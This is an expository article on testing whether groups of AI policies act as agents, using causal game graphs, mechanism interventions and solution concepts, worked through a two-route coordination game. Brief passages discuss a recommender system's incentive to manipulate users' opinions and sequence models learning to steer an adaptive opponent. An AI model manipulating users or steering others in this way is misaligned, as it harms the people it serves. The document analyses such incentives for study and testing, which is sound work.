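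Each step is a one-agent problem, so there can be several answers only if an agent is indifferent between rules. The answers are subgame perfect equilibria because every part of the game that can be solved separately has been solved that way. In the two-route game with observation, policy 2's best rule is to match policy 1's choice, at either payment. Policy 1 then takes the better-paid route, which is A when *a* = 3 and B when *a* = 1. When *a* = 2, policy 1 is indifferent, so both outcomes are possible.

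This also shows why the tester must look at rules as well as routes. Policy 2 switches from route A to route B when the payment falls, but its rule is "match" throughout, and only policy 1's rule has changed. To change policy 2's rule, the tester would again have to lower the payment for A below 0.

An acyclic graph does not limit the number of Nash equilibria in the same way. In a game from the 2021 paper, two taxis choose between an expensive hotel and a cheap one, and the second taxi sees where the first has stopped before it chooses. The relevance graph has no cycle, but Hammond and colleagues find three Nash equilibria in which neither taxi randomises, and only one of these is subgame perfect.

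When rules depend on each other in a cycle, there is none to start from, so you have to solve for them together. There may be several equilibria. For example, the same paper describes a game between two governments' cyber-defence systems in which it is an equilibrium for both to attack and also for neither to attack. But there may also be only one equilibrium, for either of two reasons.

First, the cycle may be only apparent. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each player's payoff depends on both choices, so the test draws arrows in both directions. But under the original payoffs, Alice does better by defecting whatever Bob's rule is. The arrows are there because his rule would matter in other games with the same graph.

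In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Each player's best choice really depends on which side the other favours, but the only policies that are best responses to each other are for both players to choose heads half the time. So a cycle means there could be several joint responses, but the tester can only tell from the payoffs whether there are.

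Cycles often involve only part of a group. Koller and Milch describe landowners along a new road who decide what to build as the road reaches them, working from north to south. Each cares about the neighbouring plots and can see what stands just to the north, but not what the owner across the road is choosing. Each owner's rule therefore depends on those of the owners opposite and to the south. The only cycles are between owners facing each other across the road, so one can solve the southernmost pair first and work north. With 34 owners, the full game tree has 3^68 end points, but the pair-by-pair method found an equilibrium in about an hour and 21 minutes.

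The same decomposition helps a tester. A group of ten separate pairs, each playing the two-route game, has 2^10 = 1,024 equilibria without randomisation, but the tester needs to understand only one pair.

A cycle can also form within a single agent's own decision rules, when one policy makes two choices and has no record of the first when making the second. Hammond and colleagues show that a game with such a cycle may have no Nash equilibrium if agents must randomise separately at each decision. If no agent's own rules form a cycle, the game always has at least one equilibrium.

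### Changing one mechanism at a time

A tester can also find the arrows by experiment, using the leave-one-out search in *Discovering Agents*. To find out whether mechanism W affects mechanism V, the tester fixes every other variable and mechanism, then compares V under different values of W. If V differs for any pair of values of W, under any setting of the rest, there is an arrow from W to V. Kenton and colleagues prove that this recovers the correct graph even when it has cycles.

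They also prove that the arrows into decision rules are exactly the ones s-reachability predicts. The proof assumes that agents choose well in every situation and break ties in a fixed order, and that the experimenter can set each mechanism freely. The experimenter can therefore check the results of the graphical test and the search against each other.

Fixing a policy's rule turns its decision into something like a chance variable, with set probabilities and no incoming arrows from other mechanisms. Fixing every rule but one therefore removes every cycle between different policies' rules. The remaining policy then faces an ordinary one-agent problem, which determines its response except when there are ties.

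In the two-route game, the policies choose without seeing each other. To run the search on policy 1, the tester could replace policy 2 with a script that takes route A with a fixed probability *r*. Policy 1's average payoff is then *ar* from route A and 2(1 − *r*) from route B.

| Partner's probability of A | Value of A before (a = 3) | Value of A after (a = 1) | Value of B | Best route before | Best route after |
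|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | B | B |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 | B | B |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | A | B |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | A | A |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | A | A |

Route A is better when *r* is above 2/(*a* + 2), which is 0.4 before the change and about 0.67 after it. Policy 1 therefore switches only if its partner takes A with a probability between those two values. A tester who freezes policy 2 as it was found, always on A, will see no response to the payment and could wrongly conclude that policy 1 does not depend on it. Policy 1 would respond if its partner took A half the time. The search avoids this mistake by trying different settings of the partner's rule, since a response under any one of them is enough to show the dependence.

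Holding the payment at 3 and changing the script reveals the other arrow. When the partner's probability of A rises from 0.25 to 0.75, policy 1's best route changes from B to A. Repeating both experiments with the roles reversed completes the cycle.

The number of settings grows quickly with the size of the group. With five policies and five scripted probabilities for each partner, each policy faces 5^4 = 625 combinations of partner probabilities, with two payments to try for each. Each of these 1,250 runs also has to last long enough for the policy to adapt. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that leave-one-out is not the most efficient search. Because the graphical test is sound, the tester can skip any pair of mechanisms with no open path between them.

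But skipping experiments relies on the graph being complete, and some dependences between mechanisms are easy to leave out. Kenton and colleagues discuss a system that recommends content to a user. To discourage it from manipulating the user's opinions, its designers reward it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks. In the game graph, the user's later opinions are not on a path from the recommendation to the reward, so the system appears to have no reason to influence them.

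However, if the designers fitted the click predictor to past data, a change in how users react to recommendations would change the predictor, and therefore the system's policy. The dummy-parent test does not consider this case, in which the reward mechanism responds to another mechanism. Kenton and colleagues conclude that reading incentives from the game graph is reliable only if no mechanism except a decision rule responds to another mechanism. A group of AI policies rewarded by a learnt model would fail this condition if the model's training data depended on the mechanism under test.

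### Responses that pass through another member

Even a correct set of arrows shows only direct dependences. Kenton and colleagues apply their search to an actor-critic system, a common reinforcement learning design with two components. The critic aims to predict accurately the reward each action will bring, and the actor aims to choose the action the critic rates highest. Suppose the experimenter changes how actions affect the state of the world, and hence the reward.

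The critic responds because its old predictions are now wrong. If the critic's rule is held fixed, the actor does not respond, because its objective depends only on the critic's ratings. The search therefore draws an arrow from the state's mechanism to the critic's rule but not to the actor's. If the critic can adapt, its ratings change, and the actor's choices change with them. The whole system then adjusts its actions to their effects on the world, even though no arrow runs directly from the state's mechanism to the actor's rule. To find everything that might respond to a change, the tester has to follow the arrows from the changed mechanism through each decision rule to the next.

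Holding the other members fixed can also hide a policy's reason for acting. In another of Kenton and colleagues' examples, the first agent's action affects only the second agent's utility, while the second agent's action affects both utilities. The second agent does not observe the first agent's action. While the second agent's rule is fixed, the first agent cannot affect its own utility, so it has no reason to respond to changes in the environment. The search therefore misclassifies the first agent's decision as a chance variable.

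If the second agent adapts to the first agent's rule, the first can benefit by choosing a rule that prompts a favourable response. Kenton and colleagues' assumptions exclude this strategy and leave open which agents would learn it. In a prisoner's dilemma experiment by Weis and colleagues, sequence models learnt to steer an adaptive opponent, which suggests that some AI policies can learn something similar.

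The two-route game has neither of these complications. Each policy responds directly to its own payment, and the table gives the policy's best route against every listed partner. The table doesn't show what determines the partner's probability when the partner is also adapting. When both adapt, the pair can settle on either route, whether or not the payment has fallen.

Treating the pair as one unit does not help. The tester would fix every mechanism outside the pair and leave both rules inside it free, and so would be comparing two sets of possible joint responses. Both sets depend on the solution concept.

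## Choosing a solution concept

A solution concept is a rule for which policy profiles count as possible outcomes of a game. The choice of concept can determine what a mechanism-change test shows. If policy 2 sees policy 1's route before choosing, one concept predicts that the pair will move from A to B when the payment for A falls, while another also allows the pair to stay on A. Each concept assumes something about how well the policies choose, so a tester should pick one whose assumptions the policies being tested could plausibly meet.

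Nash equilibrium does not restrict a policy's instructions for situations that never arise, so following some of those instructions could leave the policy worse off.

### Subgame perfect equilibrium

In the sequential two-route game with *a* = 3, suppose policy 2's rule is "always B". Policy 1 would get 0 on route A, so it takes B, and each policy receives 2. This is a Nash equilibrium, because policy 1 has no better route and policy 2 does best by taking B after B. Both would get 3 if they took A, but policy 1 avoids A only because policy 2 would respond with B and give up its own payment of 3. Game theorists call such a rule a non-credible threat, although policy 2 need not intend it as one. Policy 2 may never have encountered a case where policy 1 took A.

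Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfect equilibrium to rule out threats of this kind. It requires best responses in every part of the game that one can solve separately. Hammond and colleagues define these parts, called subgames, for a MAID. To find one:

1. Start with a set of variables that includes a decision. Add every variable whose mechanism is s-reachable from a decision in the set, meaning that it can matter to the best choice there.
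2. Add every variable that lies on a directed path between two variables in the set. Repeat both steps until there is nothing left to add.
3. Fix the variables outside the set at particular values. Each combination of values gives a separate subgame.

A subgame is feasible if at least one policy profile gives positive probability to the values that define it. A policy profile π is a subgame perfect equilibrium if the part of π that applies to each feasible subgame is a Nash equilibrium of that subgame. The whole game is one of its own subgames, so every subgame perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium.

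In the sequential two-route game, policy 2's route and payment form a set of this kind. Policy 1's route stays outside because policy 2 observes it, and its two values give two subgames. Only "match" is a best response in both. Leaving out randomisation, these are the profiles that are Nash equilibria at one payment or the other:

| Policy 1's route | Policy 2's rule | Before (a = 3) | After (a = 1) |
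|---|---|---|---|
| A | always A | Nash only; 3 each | Nash only; 1 each |
| A | match | subgame perfect; 3 each | not an equilibrium |
| B | always B | Nash only; 2 each | Nash only; 2 each |
| B | match | not an equilibrium | subgame perfect; 2 each |

A tester who assumes only Nash equilibrium can't predict anything from the fall in payment, since the pair could be on either route before it and on either route after it. Under subgame perfection, the pair is on A before the fall and on B after it. If the pair stays on A, at least one policy has violated the assumption. To find out which, the tester can force policy 1 onto B in a few episodes and record what policy 2 does. If policy 2 takes A, policy 1 was right to stay on A.

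### Subgames that a game tree hides

A game tree, the older way to draw a game, branches at every chance event and every decision. A subgame is one branching point and everything after it, provided that no agent in that part could confuse its situation with one elsewhere in the tree. In the hiring game, the firm cannot tell a hard-working graduate from a lazy one. Dividing the tree anywhere would separate situations that look the same to the firm, so the only subgame is the whole game.

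The tree has the same shape for the other job, where the firm's profit depends on whether the worker studied and not on temperament. In the MAID, however, the firm's decision and payoff now form a separate subgame for each value of the worker's education. Hammond and colleagues find three proper subsets of this MAID's variables that satisfy the definition, each with two subgames.

The extra subgames can change the prediction. Suppose the firm gains 3 by hiring a graduate, loses 2 by hiring a non-graduate, and loses 1 by rejecting a graduate. In one Nash equilibrium, no worker studies and the firm rejects everyone. A worker who studied would still have no job and would be worse off for studying, and the firm does better by rejecting non-graduates than by hiring them. This equilibrium is subgame perfect on the tree because the tree has no smaller subgame in which to test it. It is not subgame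 perfect on the MAID, because in the subgame where the worker has a degree, the firm gets 3 by hiring and −1 by rejecting. The firm must therefore hire graduates, and every worker studies, for a payoff of 4 or 3. Two testers who both assume subgame perfect play could predict different outcomes if one uses a tree and the other a MAID.

Extra subgames also save computing time. In *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, Fox (2024) timed how long software took to solve a game in which one agent gets a payoff only if everyone shows heads, while the others play matching pennies in pairs. The tree has no smaller subgames, but in the MAID each pair's game is a subgame. With nine agents, the software found an equilibrium about a thousand times faster from the MAID than from the tree.

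### Ties and trembles

Subgame perfection can leave an agent indifferent between two choices, and the tester then has no single prediction. Hammond and colleagues give an example with two warehouse robots. An order robot decides whether to move quickly or slowly. A tidying robot sees its speed, but not whether anything has broken, and decides whether to patrol. Moving quickly breaks something with probability 1/3. A patrol repairs any breakage, but obstructs the order robot with probability 1/2. The order robot earns 5 for a quick order or 2 for a slow one, and loses 3 for a breakage. The tidying robot earns 6 if everything ends up in working order, and pays 1 to patrol. The game tree gives these expected payoffs, with the order robot's first:

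| | Tidying robot patrols | Tidying robot does not patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Order robot moves quickly | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Order robot moves slowly | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

Seven of the eight numbers follow directly from the description. For example, a quick order without a patrol is worth 5 − 3 × 1/3 = 4 to the order robot. The exception is the order robot's 2 for moving quickly under a patrol, which assumes that an obstructed robot gets 0 altogether, with no penalty for breakages. An appendix to the paper describes obstruction this way. If obstruction cancelled only the reward, the value would be 5/2 − 1 = 1.5, and there would be no tie, which the example needs.

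In one Nash equilibrium, the order robot moves quickly and the tidying robot patrols regardless of the order robot's speed. But if the order robot moves slowly, patrolling gives the tidying robot a payoff of 5 instead of 6, so this equilibrium is not subgame perfect. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the tidying robot patrols only when the order robot moves quickly. The order robot then gets 2 at either speed, so any mixture of quick and slow can be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

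Trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, also due to Selten, asks which equilibria would survive if agents occasionally made mistakes. In a perturbed game, every decision rule must give each option some minimum probability:

π_D(d | o) ≥ ε_D(d, o) > 0

for every decision D, option *d* and observation *o*. A policy profile π is trembling-hand perfect if there is a sequence of perturbed games, with the largest minimum shrinking to zero, and a Nash equilibrium of each game such that these equilibria converge to π.

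Suppose the tidying robot wrongly fails to patrol after a quick order with probability ε, and wrongly patrols after a slow one with probability ε′. Moving quickly is then worth 2(1 − ε) + 4ε = 2 + 2ε to the order robot, and moving slowly 2(1 − ε′) + ε′ = 2 − ε′. Moving quickly is better however small these probabilities are, so in the only trembling-hand perfect equilibrium the order robot moves quickly and the tidying robot patrols only after a quick order.

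The choice of solution concept affects what a tester can conclude. Suppose the tester raises the probability of a breakage from 1/3 to 0.4. Moving quickly under a patrol is then worth half of 5 − 1.2, or 1.9, so the order robot should move slowly. Under trembling-hand perfection, the tester can predict a switch from quick to slow. Under subgame perfection alone, the order robot could have been moving slowly all along, so the tester could conclude nothing from the absence of a switch.

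Trembles don't break every tie. When *a* = 2 in the sequential two-route game, policy 1 should choose the route after which policy 2 makes fewer mistakes. But the definition only requires some sequence of shrinking mistakes, and some sequences favour each route, so it allows both.

In a simultaneous game, allowing for trembles, or small chances of a mistake, can rule out equilibria that subgame perfection allows. In the game between two governments' cyber-defence systems, attacking and holding back are equally good against a peaceful opponent, but attacking is better if the opponent attacks. Even the slightest chance of a mistaken attack therefore makes attacking the better choice. Hammond and colleagues (2021) find that mutual attack is trembling-hand perfect and mutual peace is not.

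Both equilibria of the simultaneous two-route game are more robust to small mistakes. Even after the payment has fallen, policy 1 does better on route A unless policy 2 takes B more than about a third of the time. The equilibrium on B survives small mistakes for the same reason. Subgame perfection can't rule out either equilibrium, because this game has no smaller subgames.

### Rational play and a fixed order of preference

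Kenton and colleagues' search procedure finds agents by comparing decision rules under different mechanisms, so it needs a single response to each change. Two of their assumptions are meant to provide this. First, after any change to the mechanisms, every agent maximises its expected utility in every situation it could face, so the agents play a subgame perfect equilibrium. Second, each agent breaks ties between decision rules by a fixed order of preference.

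The rational-play assumption implies that agents not only choose well but can also find out about every change and use whatever they observe.

The fixed order prevents the procedure from wrongly ruling out a mouse that wants the cheese. To check that the mouse chooses its direction for the sake of the cheese, the experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice and then moves the cheese. The choice now makes no difference, so if the mouse's decision rule still changes with the cheese, the experimenter infers that the mouse was not choosing for the sake of the consequences. But a mouse that wants the cheese could also fail this check by switching between two equally useless directions. The fixed order prevents this by making it choose the same direction every time.

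The fixed order also breaks the ties described above. In the sequential game at *a* = 2, policy 1 takes A if it ranks A first. In the robot game, an order robot moves slowly if it ranks slow first. The result is determinate but arbitrary, and it can contradict trembling-hand perfection, which favours moving quickly because the other robot might make a mistake.

In the simultaneous two-route game, neither assumption determines whether both players choose A or both choose B. Rational play allows both equilibria, and neither equilibrium contains a tie that the fixed order could break, whatever the payment.

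The fixed order does remove the equilibrium in which both policies randomise. In that equilibrium, each policy is indifferent between the routes, so it would take whichever decision rule came first in its order, which would be the required mixture only by coincidence. The only equilibrium in matching pennies is of this kind, so the two assumptions leave that game with no solution unless an even mixture happens to come first for both players. Even then, there would be no solution if the payoffs changed so that a 60:40 mixture was required.

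### Games with no equilibrium

An agent with several decisions can randomise in two ways. With a behavioural policy, it randomises separately at each decision. With a mixed policy, it draws a complete plan at the start and follows it, which lets it coordinate its choices. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in every finite game if agents can use mixed policies. The guarantee doesn't cover agents limited to behavioural policies, and an AI system that samples each action when it is needed is most naturally described as such an agent.

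The guarantee extends to behavioural policies if the agents remember enough. An agent has perfect recall if, at each decision, it observes all its earlier choices and everything it observed when it made them. It can then reproduce the effect of any mixed policy with a behavioural one, so an equilibrium in behavioural policies exists if every agent has perfect recall. Sufficient recall is a weaker condition that allows an agent to forget things as long as its own decision rules form no cycle in the relevance graph. Hammond and colleagues show that if every agent has sufficient recall, the game has at least one subgame perfect equilibrium in behavioural policies.

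Fox describes a game in which memory fails and no such equilibrium exists. Alice and Bob play matching pennies for a stake of 1, and Alice wins if the coins match. Bob has to submit his choice in advance and confirm it on the day, but by then he has forgotten it. If his two entries differ, he loses no matter what Alice shows.

Alice must randomise in any equilibrium. If she always showed the same side, Bob would enter the opposite side twice, and she would then gain by switching. She is willing to randomise only if Bob is as likely to enter heads twice as tails twice. If he enters heads with probability *p* in advance and *q* on the day, this requires *pq* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), so *q* = 1 − *p*. His entries then disagree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is at least one half. He breaks even on average when they agree, so he expects to lose at least 0.5. But he could at least break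 even by always entering a side that Alice shows no more than half the time. Bob is therefore not playing a best response, so the game has no equilibrium in behavioural policies. If he could toss one coin in advance and enter the result both times, there would be an equilibrium in which both players break even.

A team of AI policies can be in Bob's position. Fox includes teams with imperfect communication, as well as policies without memory, among the cases that need imperfect recall. Suppose two policies that can't communicate make Bob's two entries and receive equal payoffs. If they count as one agent, the game has no equilibrium in behavioural policies, but if they count as two, it has one in which Alice shows heads and both policies enter heads. They lose, but neither policy can do better by switching alone, because the entries would then disagree and they would lose just as much. Whether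 the tester has an equilibrium to use therefore depends on whether the team counts as one agent, which may be what the tester set out to discover.

Bob is forgetful, but an agent can also be absent-minded, meaning it cannot tell whether it has already made a decision. It must use the same decision rule each time, like a language model called twice with identical prompts. In an example by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, a driver passes two exits that look the same. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and never leaving is worth 1. A driver who continues past each exit with probability *c* has an expected payoff of 4*c*(1 − *c*) + *c*², which is highest at *c* = 2/3. If the value of the second exit fell to 2, the driver should always continue. A tester would have to estimate *c* over many runs to detect this change.

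When a game has no equilibrium, the formal prediction is an empty set. A tester could create one by giving the policy a record of its earlier choice or a random signal available to all its decisions, but either would change the system under test. Even when agents can use mixed policies, a subgame perfect equilibrium may not exist if they lack sufficient recall.

Fox also considers correlated equilibria, in which agents receive recommendations from a common source and none can gain by disobeying. Such equilibria always exist, but including them can lengthen the tester's list of equilibria. In the simultaneous two-route game, for example, both policies could follow a signal that picks A or B at random each time.

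### Limited policies and hidden instincts

Subgame perfection requires policy 2 to choose well in situations it may never have met, and policy 1 to expect that it will. Suppose policy 2 always matches policy 1 after B but only 60% of the time after A. Before the change, A is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to policy 1, and B is worth 2. Policy 1 therefore takes B both before and after the payment falls, which is its best choice given policy 2's mistakes. A tester who assumed subgame perfect play would expect policy 1 to take A before the change, and might wrongly conclude that it doesn't respond to payments.

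A tester can account for such limits by having the rationality relation require less of an agent than a best response. Weaker requirements call for larger changes to the environment. Suppose the mouse always picks one side, but accepts either if their expected payoffs differ by no more than 0.5. Moving the cheese changes the advantage of going right from 0.4 to −0.4, so this mouse may not switch. If the cheese is worth 2 instead of 1, moving it changes the advantage from 0.8 to −0.8, and the mouse has to switch.

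In *Sequential Causal Games*, Maiti and Bareinboim (2026) assume that each agent has an instinctive action, which the other solution concepts leave out. This action depends on hidden circumstances that also affect the payoffs. An agent can follow its instinct, ignore it, or note what it is inclined to do and then decide. Noting the instinct can help because the instinct carries information about circumstances the agent cannot observe.

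They illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each prisoner's circumstances are unfavourable 60% of the time. In one environment, the prisoners' instincts about their circumstances are always right, and in the other they are always wrong. Prisoners who ignore their instincts face the same game in both environments, and average −1.9 each if they always defect. Prisoners who follow their instincts average 0 in the first environment and −2.4 in the second. In the second environment, they can raise their average to 0 by doing the opposite of what they are inclined to do.

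In a causal Nash equilibrium, agents also choose how to use their instincts. They play a preliminary game in which each selects a class of policies, such as those that ignore instinct or those that take it into account. The payoffs in the preliminary game are the Nash equilibrium payoffs of the main game under those selections. The agents then play a Nash equilibrium of the main game, using only the classes selected in an equilibrium of the preliminary one. Maiti and Bareinboim argue that a causal Nash equilibrium exists if the game has a finite horizon and agents have perfect recall. *Learning in Causal Markov Games*, a later paper by the pair, gives a simpler definition without the preliminary game, which requires that no agent can gain by switching to any other policy that takes account of the observed state and its own instinct.

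A tester using this concept would have to record what each prisoner was inclined to do as well as what they did. Suppose the tester moves the prisoners from the environment with correct instincts to the one with wrong instincts. A tester who assumes ordinary Nash equilibrium would treat the game as unchanged, with nothing for the prisoners to respond to. But prisoners who had been following their instincts would have to start opposing them to keep their payoff of 0. They would still cooperate in favourable circumstances and defect in unfavourable ones, so only a record of their inclinations would reveal that their decision rule had reversed. In an AI system, the inclination might be the action that a trained policy proposes before another component decides whether to carry it out.

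Neither definition determines which route is taken in the simultaneous two-route game. Because the game has no hidden circumstances, instincts carry no information about the payments, and both routes remain equilibria under the simpler definition. The version with a preliminary game requires a single Nash equilibrium payoff for each combination of selections. The two-route game has several, including 3 and 2 before the change and 1 and 2 after it, so the tester would have to select an equilibrium before applying that definition.

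## Comparing the equilibria before and after the change

The simultaneous two-route game has three Nash equilibria before the change and three after it, and two policy profiles are equilibria in both cases. The tester then has to work out which conclusions hold for every equilibrium and which depend on the one the policies play.

### Rationality relations and sets of answers

Hammond and colleagues define an agent's rationality relation as a set of pairs, each made up of a setting of the other mechanisms and a decision rule the agent might adopt in response. Every setting must have at least one such rule and may have several.

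In the two-route game, let *r* be the probability that policy 1's partner takes A. Policy 1's best route is B when *r* is below 2/(*a* + 2) and A when *r* is above it. If policy 1 plays best responses, its relation therefore allows only one rule on each side of this threshold. At the threshold, it allows any rule, including every mixture of A and B.

A policy profile is a rational outcome if each agent's relation allows its decision rule, given the rest of the profile and the environment. When each agent makes one decision and plays best responses, the rational outcomes are the Nash equilibria. There may be no rational outcome, even though each relation always allows some decision rule. In matching pennies without randomisation, for example, each player has a best response to whichever side the other shows, but for every pair of sides, one player would do better by switching.

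Each rational outcome fixes all the probabilities in the game. A question such as "How likely is policy 1 to take A after the change?" therefore has one answer for each rational outcome. If R(M_I) is the set of rational outcomes once intervention I has changed game M, the answer to a query about an event *x* is the set

{ Pr^π(x_I) : π ∈ R(M_I) }.

Observing the agents can shrink this set. If both policies take A in one episode at *a* = 3, they can't be in the equilibrium where both always take B, but they could still be randomising. Hammond and colleagues keep a rational outcome in the set as long as it gives the observation positive probability. Ten such episodes in a row would therefore not rule out the randomising equilibrium, even though it produces such a run only about once in 90 million tries. If the tester could inspect policy 1's decision rule and found "always A", only the equilibrium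 where both always take A would remain.

### The two-route game at three payments

For both policies to randomise in equilibrium, each must be indifferent between the routes, so each must take A with probability 2/(*a* + 2). This gives the full set of equilibria, with the average payment to each policy:

| Equilibrium | a = 3 | a = 1 | a = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always take A | 3 | 1 | not an equilibrium |
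| Both always take B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both randomise | 1.2 (A with probability 2/5) | 0.67 (A with probability 2/3) | not an equilibrium |

When *a* falls from 3 to 1, all three equilibria survive, but in the randomising equilibrium the policies take A more often, even though A has become less valuable. Each policy's probabilities have to keep its partner indifferent, and when the payment for A is lower, a policy is willing to take A only if its partner is more likely to be there. A tester who expects a lower payment to make a route less popular would misread this shift, although two best-responding policies would behave this way if they moved from one randomising equilibrium to the other.

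If a pair of policies stays at its original equilibrium, each policy gets the same payoff in the main run as in the control, which is 1 at A and 2 at B. Comparing the runs therefore can't show whether those policies are able to adapt.

Only the randomising pair gives different results. With the old probabilities, both policies take A in 16% of episodes and both take B in 36%, so each averages 0.16 × 1 + 0.36 × 2 = 0.88 in the control. Each averages 0.67 in the new randomising equilibrium. This pair therefore does worse when informed of the change, even though each policy is playing a best response.

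A larger change removes the ambiguity. At *a* = −1, route B is better for each policy whatever its partner does, so the only equilibrium is for both to take B. A pair that was on A has to move if its members play best responses, and each policy then gets 2 in the main run, compared with −1 in the control. A payment of exactly 0 would be too high, because staying on A would still be a best response. If the policies might ignore gains smaller than some amount ε, the payment must be below −ε.

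This change is useful only for a pair that starts on A. No value of *a* gives a pair on B a reason to leave, so the tester would instead have to lower the payment for B to test that pair.

### Causal models with cycles

Other causal models have the same difficulty when variables depend on each other in a cycle. Halpern's *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* considers two variables that can each be 0 or 1, with the equations X = Y and Y = X. The solutions are X = Y = 0 and X = Y = 1. These equations describe the two-route game without randomisation, where each policy's best route is whichever one its partner takes. Halpern compares such equations to supply and demand, or to populations of rabbits and wolves, and treats their solutions as equilibria.

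When there are several solutions, a claim can hold in all of them or only in some, and Halpern's logic has separate expressions for the two cases. The expressions mean the same thing if there is always exactly one solution, but they differ here. The claim "X is 0 or 1" holds in every solution, but neither "X is 0" nor "X is 1" does. Similarly, a tester of the two-route game can be sure that two non-randomising policies will end up on the same route without knowing which.

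Claims about every solution are trivially true if there are no solutions. Another of Halpern's examples has the equations X = Y and Y = −X. If the variables can be −1, 0 or 1, the only solution is for both to be 0. If we remove 0 from the options, there is no solution, much as matching pennies has no equilibrium without randomisation. If a group of policies had no equilibrium, it would be true both that the group moves to B in every equilibrium and that it stays on A in every equilibrium. A tester who reports what happens in every equilibrium should therefore first check that there is at least one.

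An intervention can also change the number of solutions. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, give an example with three variables and random noise terms e₁, e₂ and e₃:

x₁ = x₂ + e₁
x₂ = x₁ + x₃ + e₂
x₃ = −x₁ + e₃

Substituting the third equation into the second cancels x₁ and leaves x₂ = e₂ + e₃, so there is one solution. If someone fixes x₃ at 1, the first two equations require e₁ + e₂ to equal −1, which has probability zero. The model then has no solution, because the third variable no longer offsets the feedback between the other two. If someone also fixes x₂ at 1, the model has a solution again.

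In a finite game where every agent has sufficient recall, fixing one policy leaves a smaller game that still has an equilibrium. But the number of equilibria can change, so the tester has to solve the smaller game from scratch.

One objection to set-valued answers is that a response with several possible values is not well defined. Judea Pearl's standard causal model avoids this problem by requiring a unique solution. *Settable Systems* (White and Chalak, 2009) extends Pearl's model to agents that optimise and interact, without requiring a unique solution. It partitions the system and gives each partition its own response functions. Each variable is both a response to other variables and a cause that others respond to.

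In the two-route game, one partition would separate the two policies, and policy 1's response function would give its best route for any setting of policy 2. Another partition would put both in one block, with a function that gives their joint response to any payment. The tester would then have a single answer, but would need to know the joint function. "Both take the better-paid route" and "both stay put unless a lone mover would gain" are equally well-defined functions. If both policies are on A when the payment falls to 1, the first function predicts that they move to B, and the second predicts that they stay.

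Hammond and colleagues point out that settable systems specify the algorithms agents use to choose actions and the procedure that selects one equilibrium from many. Causal games leave both open. A tester who knows exactly how the policies learn, and where they start, may be able to write down the joint function. If the tester knows only the payments and assumes best responses, there is no basis for writing that function, and the tester should report the set of equilibria.

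### What each way of reporting a set supports

A tester can report that something happens in at least one equilibrium or in every equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues also suggest reporting the highest and lowest values across the equilibria, or putting a probability distribution over them. These ways of reporting support different conclusions about agency.

If a result occurs in some equilibrium, it is compatible with the assumption that the policies play best responses, but it supports that assumption only weakly, because a group without agency might produce the same result. A result that occurs in no equilibrium is more informative. For example, if policy 1 always takes A after the change while policy 2 always takes B, at least one of them is not playing a best response, or the pair is still learning.

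If a result occurs in every equilibrium, the tester has a prediction that the policies could fail to meet. To test agency, this result must also differ from what the policies were doing before. The tester can check this by working out whether the profile observed before the change is still an equilibrium after it. If it is not, a group that keeps playing it fails the test, provided that its members knew of the change and had time to adapt. If it is still an equilibrium, as for a pair on A when *a* falls to 1, continuing to play it is not evidence for or against agency.

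Bounds are more useful for judging how well or badly the policies could do. After *a* falls to 1, each policy's average payment is between 0.67 and 2 in any equilibrium, compared with 1.2 to 3 before the change. If any equilibrium before the change could lead to any equilibrium after it, the average payment could fall by as much as 2.33 or rise by as much as 0.8. The probability that a policy takes A ranges from 0 to 1 both before and after, so its bounds provide no evidence about agency.

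Averaging over the equilibria with a probability distribution gives a single number, but that number may mainly reflect the choice of distribution. Suppose the tester considers only the two equilibria without randomisation and treats them as equally likely. Each policy then takes A with probability 0.5 both before and after A's payment falls to 1, so the change has no average effect. If the tester adds the randomising equilibrium and gives all three equal weight, the average rises from 0.47 to 0.56, so cutting A's payment appears to make the policies choose A more often. To justify either result, the tester would need evidence about which equilibria the policies reach.

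Averages also hide what each group does. Suppose that half of 100 pairs are on route A and half are on route B. After the change, every pair in one population stays on its route, while every pair in another population switches. Half the pairs are on A before and after the change in both populations, so a tester who records only the averages can't tell the two populations apart. The tester has to record where each pair started and where it ended up.

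### Highest and lowest equilibria

In games of strategic complements, the tester can predict the direction of a response without knowing which equilibrium the agents will play. In these games, a higher action becomes more attractive to each agent when the others choose higher actions. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1990 that such games have a highest and a lowest equilibrium, with all the others in between. If a change makes higher actions less attractive to every agent, whatever the others do, neither the highest nor the lowest equilibrium can rise.

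We can see why by starting every agent at its highest action and letting them all repeatedly move to their best responses. Their actions fall until they reach the highest equilibrium. After the change, every best response is at least as low as before, so the actions fall at least as far. Starting from the lowest actions and working up shows that the lowest equilibrium is also no higher than before.

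The two-route game has this structure if we count A as the higher action. Policy 1's gain from choosing A instead of B is (*a* + 2)*r* − 2, which increases with both *r*, the partner's probability of A, and the payment *a*. Cutting the payment therefore can't raise the highest or lowest equilibrium. Both stay the same when *a* falls to 1, and the highest drops from A to B when *a* falls to −1. The result does not cover equilibria between the highest and lowest, so the probability of A in the randomising equilibrium can rise, as it does from 2/5 to 2/3 when *a* falls to 1.

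The result is more useful when there are more than two actions. Suppose two policies each choose an effort level of 0, 1 or 2, and the tester lowers a subsidy *s* from 1 to 0. If the partner's effort is *y*, a policy gains *s* + *y* − 0.5 by raising its own effort from 0 to 1, and *s* + *y* − 2.5 by raising it from 1 to 2.

| Partner's effort | Best response before (s = 1) | Best response after (s = 0) |
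|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |

Without randomisation, the pair can be at 1 or 2 before the change, and at 0 or 1 after it. A pair found at 2 must therefore come down, and a pair found at 1 must stay there or fall to 0. If a pair found at 1 settles higher, the tester has evidence against best-response play without having to know how the pair selects its equilibrium.

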